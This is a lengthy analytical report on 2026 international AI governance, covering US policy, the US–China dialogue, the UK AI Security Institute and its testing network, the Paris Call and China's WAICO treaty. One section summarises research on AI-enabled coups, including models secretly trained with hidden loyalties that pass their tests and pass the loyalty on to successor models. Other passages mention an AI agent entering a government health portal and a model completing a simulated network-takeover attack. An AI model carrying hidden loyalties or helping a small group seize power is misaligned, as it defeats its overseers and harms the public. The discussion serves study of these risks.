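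Trump repeated the position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). So the administration accepts that AI is dangerous in some ways but objects to anyone else deciding how the United States should respond.

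The United States is more willing to cooperate when it leads or negotiates directly. In the week of Kratsios's speech, Trump proposed to the UN General Assembly that an AI system should help verify the ban on biological weapons. The United States also initiated the supply-chain declaration that Singapore signed. The most important arrangement of this kind is with China.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

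After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' statements, which were almost identical except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them an AI dialogue.

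On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later, his department helped produce the new chip rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate.

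Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report. In the Chinese account, the two countries will cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. For now the dialogue consists of an agenda and an agreed alert channel, and neither government has announced any limit on the AI it will build.

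A stronger agreement between these two countries could achieve a lot. Together they have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and two governments can bargain more easily than 190. If the main danger is a race between them, they have to stop it. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 without consulting the rest of the world, and it probably made other countries safer.

Such an agreement would still leave out most of the people whom AI affects. In the earlier example, the safeguard costs 10 and the United States bears 5% of the harm, so it acts alone only once the total harm passes 200. Suppose China bears another 15%. If the two countries counted each other's losses as well as their own, they would adopt the safeguard once the harm passed 50, because their combined share would then exceed 10. That is a large improvement on 200, but the two countries would still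 have no selfish reason to prevent harms between 10 and 50.

Other countries would also lack information. The alert channel connects two governments, and nothing announced so far would oblige either to tell Australia that an American agent had entered its Medicare portal. The two powers might even agree on measures that other countries would strongly oppose, such as keeping smaller states from developing their own frontier models. Under global governance, those states would at least help write the rules.

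### The case for American leadership

Overseeing frontier AI requires experts who can test models and the authority to stop a release, and the United States has both. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses frontier models, and in June the department took Fable off the market three days after its launch. An international organisation would have to build this capacity from nothing, after negotiations that could take years. However, acting quickly can also lead to mistakes. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, customers worldwide lost a useful product for very little gain in safety.

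Americans can challenge such decisions openly, while people in China have no comparable way to contest their government's AI policy. Within five weeks of the letter, a company had sued and members of both parties had questioned Kessler in Congress. In November the president's party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections. But courts have less control over export decisions than over most other government actions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

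Supporters of American leadership also fear an authoritarian state taking the lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that American laboratories could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies. He predicted that the US government would be running its own AI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought a government chain of command would be safer than leaving such power to a start-up's chief executive.

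In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as capable as humans across all cognitive tasks. The commission assumed that China would race to build AGI whatever the United States did. But if Bremmer and Suleyman are right that each government mainly fears the other's lead, an American crash programme would give China a strong reason to start one too. Since the recommendation, the US government has left frontier development to companies and influenced them through licences, contracts and private letters.

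### How AI could remove the need for consent

A national project would also put the most capable AI under the control of very few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use such AI to seize power.

They begin by noting that anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow failed to take power partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader's need for other people's cooperation limits what he can do even when the courts and legislature have failed.

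If a government replaced most of its soldiers with autonomous weapons and most of its officials with AI agents, the head of state could order that these systems obey him personally, perhaps using an emergency as an excuse. He would then need the cooperation of only the few people who build and maintain them, and AI might eventually do that work too.

The plotters might be outside government. A company executive could have a model trained with a hidden loyalty, and the model could otherwise behave normally and pass its tests. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The armed forces might buy these systems without knowing whom they would ultimately obey.

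A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI to itself. The group could run huge numbers of copies to plan strategy, find weaknesses in an opponent's computer networks and design weapons. In the past, this work would have required thousands of skilled people, some of whom would probably have objected or told a journalist.

AI researchers currently provide some of this resistance. Reis recalls that in 2018 Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military AI programme. They had influence because they were hard to replace. A company whose models did most of its research could more easily ignore a protest, and fewer people would understand the work well enough to warn the public about it.

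For a coup of this kind, AI would have to obey the wrong people and work reliably in place of soldiers and officials, and governments would have to give it those jobs without adequate safeguards. It would not need goals of its own. Such a coup would be much harder if opponents had AI of similar quality. Armies and ministries still consist mostly of people, so there is time to set conditions before machines replace them. AI could even make coups more difficult if developers trained it to refuse illegal orders and outsiders could check that they had done so, because plotters could not coerce it by threatening a family, as they can with people.

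### Stronger checks at home or a global body

Davidson and colleagues mostly propose remedies that a country can adopt by itself. They want developers to train models not to help with coups and to look for hidden loyalties, and they want no small group to have sole access to the most capable systems. Congress could require much of this without a treaty. Foreign inspectors could add some protection, because plotters who controlled the American agencies would still have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, which would alert everyone else. But inspectors could not reverse a coup in a country with nuclear weapons, and a global body strong enough to try might itself be dangerous.

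Even if no one attempts a coup, US control is a problem for foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. In 2020 the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Customers in the United Kingdom, one of America's closest allies, had no special protection from the Fable suspension. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, noted afterwards that they had lost access and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). He also pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

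Foreign users benefited in June because Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign. American businesses also lost access to the models, which gave them their own reasons to complain. If the company had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners, and there would have been much less pressure in Washington to restore their access.

Better checks within the United States would not protect people abroad. Congress could pass a clear law after a full debate, and the courts could uphold it, even if it cut off every hospital in Kenya from American AI. Kenyans would need a promise that the United States could not easily break, such as a treaty that guaranteed notice and continued access to essential services. This is an argument for international rules, but such a treaty would not require a global body that runs AI laboratories or approves models.

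Alternatively, Kenyans could use AI that the United States cannot switch off. Gomes favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own equipment. These would keep working regardless of what the Commerce Department told their developer. But users can also remove their safeguards, and most countries lack the computing power to train replacements when the models become outdated. Gomes therefore proposes building safeguards into chips and creating a multilateral institution for AI, similar to the IAEA for nuclear technology.

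### Whether the argument applies to China

The coup argument applies to China at least as strongly. China has no competitive national elections, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. But its leaders depend on soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their decisions, so AI that replaced these people would remove one of the few limits on the leadership. The party also has reason to fear hidden loyalties in AI systems, since a rival faction could use them against it. Methods for detecting these loyalties might be a good subject for the dialogue with Washington, because both governments would want to know whether their own systems were safe from such tampering.

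Foreigners have no more say in China's government than in that of the United States. China has less power to cut off foreign users of its AI as long as its companies keep releasing open-weight models, because it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. But it can restrict exports of rare earths and of minerals such as gallium and germanium, as it has already done against the United States.

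The comparison with China is a good reason to prefer an American lead, but not a reason for the United States to make the important decisions alone. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India also have elections and independent courts. If they had a say in when a model could be withdrawn, the United States could keep its lead over China, and some of the people who depend on American AI would at least be represented. All four signed the November declaration with the United States, but it covers protecting technology and supply chains. The Commerce Department can still switch off a model in London without consulting anyone there.

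## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its international network

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's technology ministry, examines many American models, often before their public release, although British ministers cannot stop an American official from withdrawing a model. The institute offers an option between national and global control, in which one capable national body tests models made elsewhere and shares its findings with other governments.

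The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce that had started with £100 million. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech.

### Access by agreement

The institute has no legal power to inspect a model, demand documents or delay a release. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its staff check whether a model could help someone hack computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it might escape human control. They send their findings to the developer and publish some of them.

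In April 2026 the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The institute tested the model on a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-protected one. But other governments could now compare Anthropic's own account of the model with the institute's results.

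Companies have not always given the institute access to their models when they said they would. At a summit in 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had still not let the institute test their models before release. Companies may also stop cooperating if testing becomes expensive for them.

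Suppose a company sees a one in five chance that the institute will find a serious flaw, which would cost 10 to fix. The expected cost of the test is then 2, so the company will agree to it if free expert testing is worth 3. If the institute could also block the release until the flaw was fixed, and the delay cost another 10, the expected cost would rise to 4 and the company would refuse. So the institute gets access partly because it cannot block releases. If Parliament wanted to give the institute that power, it would have to make access compulsory too.

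The institute also needs the consent of the developers' home government. On its face, the June 2026 directive against Anthropic applied to British government testers too. The US government could therefore end the institute's work on American models even if the companies wanted it to continue.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK announced the institute around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and all 28 countries represented there, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promising to cooperate. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, and the main Western developers agreed on testing before release. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was binding.

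At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promise had no legal force. In 2025 Time reported that Google DeepMind gave the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and no authority had the power to settle the matter. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law later turned parts of the Seoul promise into legal duties.

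France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and changed the title from "Safety" to "Action". About 60 countries and organisations signed the final statement, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United States gave no clear reason, although Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation in his speech. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the two countries seemed to object for opposite reasons, since the Americans found even a vague text too onerous. She thought the summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments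 into requirements. The signatories only "note" those commitments in the statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*.

In New Delhi in February 2026, about 90 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed another voluntary declaration. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, and evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration. The summits illustrate the trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues described, because the governments with the most at stake all signed only when they had to commit to little.

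### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments signed it alongside companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The first list of governments, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and by 23 November Macron spoke of 18 leaders.

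The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Bessent joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google's absence is awkward for the UK because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. That could help a country like Sierra Leone, which has no large testing institute. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This promise covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts, such as the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

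Other commitments are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decide when that is. Governments and companies agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help. The two published versions differ slightly. The Dutch government's text includes verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian one lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

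Nothing in the Call is binding. CeSIA, the French safety centre, said it lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents but told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that the promises would fail without regulators to follow them up, as earlier voluntary standards had. Macron later proposed making acceptance of the principles a condition of market access, which would answer part of this criticism if governments adopted it.

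### The network of national institutes

Other governments began founding similar institutes soon after Bletchley, and the UK made agreements with them one at a time. In 2024, for example, ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced plans for the two countries' institutes to work together as part of the growing network. In November 2024, the institutes met in San Francisco and formally launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

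In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The United States had already dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes its work more accurately, because members try to agree on how to measure what a model can do and leave each government to decide whether the result is acceptable.

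The members have tested models together several times. In early exercises, small differences in how two teams set up the same test could change the results, which made it hard for one country to rely on another's findings. In 2025 the institutes moved on to testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They also tested in several languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. This technical work is slow, but any international rule would need it, because states could not enforce a capability threshold if their laboratories disagreed about whether a model had crossed it.

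China does not belong to the network, which has ten founding members. A group of Chinese research bodies formed their own association for AI safety and development in February 2025, but it is not a member either. China's absence matters less for models that Chinese companies have already released with open weights, because the institutes can test them without the developer's permission. But the members cannot see Chinese models before release, and Chinese experts do not help decide what counts as a dangerous result. If the network eventually proposes a threshold for international action, the Chinese government will have little reason to treat that threshold as neutral.

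The network was also not designed to pass on urgent warnings. Australia was a founding member, yet its AI Safety Institute heard of the Medicare breach only nine days after OpenAI's email. France tried to create something closer to an alert system within the G7, a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States declined to join the other six countries in a statement on the proposal, and a White House official said the administration was worried about needless bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, citing Politico Europe. France planned to try again in December.

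### Speed and its price

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this way of working in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They argue that rules need frequent revision by people with technical knowledge, because even developers do not fully understand what their models can do and the models keep changing after release. Like Klein and Patrick, they expect several overlapping bodies to act sooner than a single one, and add that if one fails, the others can continue. Kerry and colleagues accept that some efforts will duplicate others, and regard this as a series of natural experiments that show which arrangements work.

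The record supports them on speed. Governments went from the first summit to a working network of institutes in about a year, while a modern trade round can take many years. But this was partly because nobody had to give anything up. A treaty on pre-release testing would have taken longer because governments would have had to agree on what happens to a company that refuses.

Kerry and colleagues compare their model to the internet, which has no central governing body. Engineers and other interested groups write its technical standards in loosely connected organisations, and this has worked for decades. But companies follow internet standards out of self-interest, because they could not connect to everyone else otherwise, whereas a company that ignores an AI safety standard can still sell its model and may even get it to market sooner. The comparison therefore works well for test methods,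 which every institute gains from sharing, and poorly for limits on what developers may build. Kerry and colleagues also see a warning in the internet's history, since engineers had to add security and privacy protections after the network had spread.

They also appeal to network effects, the idea that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. Ten institutes can form 45 pairs, and twenty could form 190. But most of those pairs would have little to exchange if only two or three institutes had access to unreleased models. An eleventh member would learn a great deal from the British and American institutes, which would learn less from it.

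This inequality affects what the institutes examine. British ministers set the AI Security Institute's priorities, and they chose security over bias. A government worried about how a model treats a minority language or religion therefore cannot rely on the institute to investigate. At its launch the network had one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Kerry and colleagues want poorer countries to have wider access, particularly to the bodies that write technical standards. But they expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded economic and security allies, and less common ground in broader groups. They think no wider consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree. Without China, one of the two main competitors in AI, the network can do useful work but cannot settle the race between them.

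For a small state, an alliance of expert institutes is still better than depending entirely on the developer. The state can read published results and ask British experts for help without waiting for a treaty. However, if the experts find something alarming, neither the small state nor the UK can order an American company to act on it. Binding inspection would address that weakness, but it would be much harder to achieve politically.

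### Britain's plan for the G20

The institute has become more worried. In a letter that the government published on 30 November 2026, it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

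Burnham wants the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He has proposed that people should be able to direct AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and that AI should serve the public good. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Leaders would adopt the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, though Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

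The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over the institutes' network and the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership but stresses that the plan needs both countries' support. Burnham would have to persuade an American president who had rejected "globalist regulation" in front of other leaders eleven days before the letter appeared.

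Parliament has not passed a law on frontier AI. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government now intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is reasonable, arguably, because a strict British law might lead companies to withhold their models from the institute's testers or from British customers. But the UK could require early access and incident reports from any developer that sells there, as the EU already demands documents and reports, without waiting for the US or China. It could then ask the rest of the G20 to adopt rules it had already tried. Until it does this, the institute can warn the prime minister that a model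 is dangerous, but he can only pass the warning on to the company.

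## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is outside both the network of testing institutes and the Paris Call. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. WAICO gives votes to many states that Western-led bodies leave out. It mainly works to spread AI to countries that have little of it, and does much less to restrain the companies that build AI.

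### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative was a statement of principles and had no members or staff. In it, the Chinese government argued that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and that no group of states should obstruct the others.

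On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). His government issued a 13-point action plan at the same time. Its principles include keeping AI safe and controllable, but most concern sovereignty, development, fairness and open cooperation. The state broadcaster CGTN (June 2026) presented the project as a response to developing countries' wish to close the digital technology gap. A government white paper also called for the UN to lead AI governance, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*, so China does not openly present WAICO as a rival to the UN.

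No country had formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, as Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, noted. Twenty-nine signed that day. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* gives a full list, which matches Stan's regional totals:

- Asia: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
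- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- Europe and Latin America: Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, Yicai (2026) reported. No G7 or EU country signed in July, and neither did India.

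The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and the Russian government accepted it on 18 November (Vesti.ru, 2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. Unless a third state has also ratified the agreement, WAICO does not yet legally exist.

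### What the agreement creates

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article and describes a simple structure with only two organs, a Council of all member states and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026). The Council meets in plenary once a year, elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and can create subsidiary bodies.

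The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. If all 38 signatories ratify, the quorum will be 26, and if only 26 members vote, 18 of them can overrule China. If all 38 vote, China needs 12 allies to block a decision. China has no formal veto, whereas the United States can block the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions alone.

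Early on, however, the organization may have only three members, and two would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. This would happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. Even so, if China, Russia and one other state were the first members, China and Russia could outvote the third and adopt the rules of procedure and the first scale of contributions before most signatories had a vote. The other signatories can prevent this by ratifying quickly.

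Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may also consider what each can afford. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects, and it can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. A company that sells AI to member states could therefore help fund the body that coordinates their technical standards. Cihon and colleagues worried about this sort of opening for corporate influence. A member can leave with at least a year's notice, but must still pay what it owes.

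WAICO covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, support open-source development, share good practice and align members' strategies, rules and standards. None of the provisions Magliveras describes requires a member to test a model, report an incident or limit what its companies build. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital's computers, Kenya could complain to China in the Council, but it would have no more right to an explanation than Australia had from OpenAI.

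Magliveras thinks that WAICO could later write binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would find these hard to ignore. WAICO's members would first have to agree to them, and states that joined for access to technology may not want new restrictions on it.

### Measuring what WAICO stands for

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a June 2026 study by William Guey and colleagues, compares the proposed body with 14 other international instruments and institutions. For each one, the researchers recorded who may join and gave a point for each of five formal features: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how strongly its founding text emphasises various principles, with 0 for no emphasis, 0.5 for some and 1 for strong emphasis. Five of these scores go into an index:

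orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act has an orientation of −2.0, which is only possible with no emphasis on the first three principles and strong emphasis on the other two: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2. WAICO's +2.0 could come from more than one set of scores. No emphasis on rights and strong emphasis on everything else would give 3 − 1 = 2, but so would strong emphasis on the first three principles and some emphasis on both rights and safety. We therefore can't tell from the total alone whether WAICO neglected rights or just gave them less weight.

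The table shows seven of the fifteen cases. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil.

| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Formal features (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | BRICS members | +2.0 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | African states | +1.5 | 2 |
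| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | EU states | −2.0 | 5 |

The index is slightly biased towards positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts only two. A text that strongly emphasised all five would score +1 despite favouring neither side, and UNESCO's +1.0 may reflect only this bias. Averaging the principles on each side before subtracting would remove the bias, and the EU and WAICO would still be at opposite ends.

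Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing multilateral organisation is open to any state regardless of its political values and also centres its agenda on development. They exclude the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that is open to all and works on the digital divide, because it is a technical agency and not a general AI body. That makes the gap WAICO fills rather narrow. Their evidence on priorities is more persuasive. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies puts development at the centre of its work, while six of the other seven do.

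The study predates the agreement, and Guey and colleagues could credit WAICO with only one of the five formal features. The signed text provides for most or all of them. As they predicted, the members are mostly developing countries, and the agreement sets no political condition for joining. They also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed themselves to human rights and democratic values. The overlap is small, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, so joining one does not rule out joining the other.

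Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, and they declare no competing interests. They published their scores and data, so others can redo the coding. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether independent coders would reach the same scores. Another weakness is that they based WAICO's position on China's own promises, but based the positions of several other bodies on negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

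### What developing countries gain

A government can join WAICO without holding competitive elections or promising to. This suits authoritarian states, but democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa also signed. For them the main attraction is probably practical. Kazakhstan's government wanted a forum where it could learn from other countries' practice, build its AI capacity and narrow the technological gap, according to Zakon.kz (2026).

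American policy also gives these countries a reason to look for other suppliers. Foreign users lost access to Claude Fable 5 a month before the signing. The new American chip rule singles out five countries, and three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are WAICO signatories. WAICO cannot supply Nvidia chips, but it may help members find Chinese models, engineers and data centres. How much help they get depends on budgets and projects that the Council has yet to settle.

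A seat also has some value in itself. At the launch, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guey and colleagues think WAICO could work best as a place where developing countries agree on a position to take to the UN. WAICO could do this without writing any rules.

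Joining does not commit a country to siding with China on everything. Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control, and Kenya is a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes. A country can want more AI for its schools and hospitals and also want someone to inspect the most dangerous models.

### One power as host and leader

Critics can fairly ask whether WAICO replaces dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, keeps the official treaty documents and ratified first. It also has far more AI capacity than the other members. By the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, China has about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Even if the other 37 signatories owned all of the 10% outside China and the United States, China would still have 60% of the group's total. Its real share must be much higher, because Europe, Japan and South Korea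 are not members.

China says WAICO is independent. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works through consultation and joint contribution. The voting rules partly support the claim of independence, since members can outvote China. According to Xinhua, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised Chinese leadership at the launch and said WAICO could become a leading international institution. States that chose to join presumably see a strong sponsor as an advantage, because a body run entirely by poor countries would have little AI to share.

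Hosting an international organisation gives a country some power over it, but not necessarily control. The UN often criticises the United States, although its headquarters are in New York. In 1988, however, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly had to move a meeting to Geneva to hear him. Whether a critic of the Chinese government could enter Shanghai to address WAICO will depend on the hosting terms China agrees to and whether it keeps to them.

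China probably gains more influence from supplying AI than from votes or visas. If members get AI as a service from data centres run by Chinese companies, China could threaten to switch it off, as the United States did with Fable. A government that expected this would hesitate before voting against China. Open-weight models do not carry this risk, so WAICO's open-source work could make its members more independent, while matching them with suppliers could make them more dependent.

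Standards raise a similar problem. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonised technical standards and compatible systems among WAICO's main functions. Compatible systems are cheaper and let a country change supplier. But if Chinese engineers write most of the standards, Chinese products may be the easiest for members to buy. That would narrow members' choices in practice, even though China promises that each country can choose its own path.

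### Diversity between states and within them

China argues that countries differ in their histories, religions and political systems, so no country should impose its values on others through AI rules. In its view, each state should decide what AI may do on its territory. Indonesia could then regulate religious content more strictly than Brazil, and neither would need approval from the EU or the United States.

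This has considerable merit, because a small country is itself a minority in the world, and sovereignty may be its best defence against a larger one. Laos, for instance, has about eight million people and little chance of influencing American developers. If WAICO helped Laos build AI that worked well in Lao, its main language, Lao would be better able to compete with English and Chinese.

Cultural pluralism is the view that different ways of life and moral traditions should continue to have real influence over how AI behaves and is used. Respect for state sovereignty protects pluralism between countries, but lets each government decide how far to protect it at home. Laos, for example, officially recognises 50 ethnic groups, and its government would decide whether an AI system also served speakers of Hmong or Khmu. Subsidiarity goes further, because it could favour decisions by a region or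 community over those made in the capital.

The danger is greatest where a government is hostile to a minority. In 2018 UN investigators concluded that Myanmar's army had committed grave crimes against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and that people had used Facebook to spread hatred against them. Myanmar is a founding member of WAICO. If Myanmar asked for help with AI that could identify faces or monitor social media, other members would find it hard to object on behalf of the Rohingya while accepting that each state chooses its own path.

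Chinese officials usually answer such criticism by saying that powerful countries invoke human rights selectively to pressure governments they dislike, and that development is a human right too. The first point is often true, but that is a reason to apply the same standard to everyone, including the powerful. The second is a good reason to share AI with poor countries, but it doesn't justify making the Rohingya give up protection in exchange.

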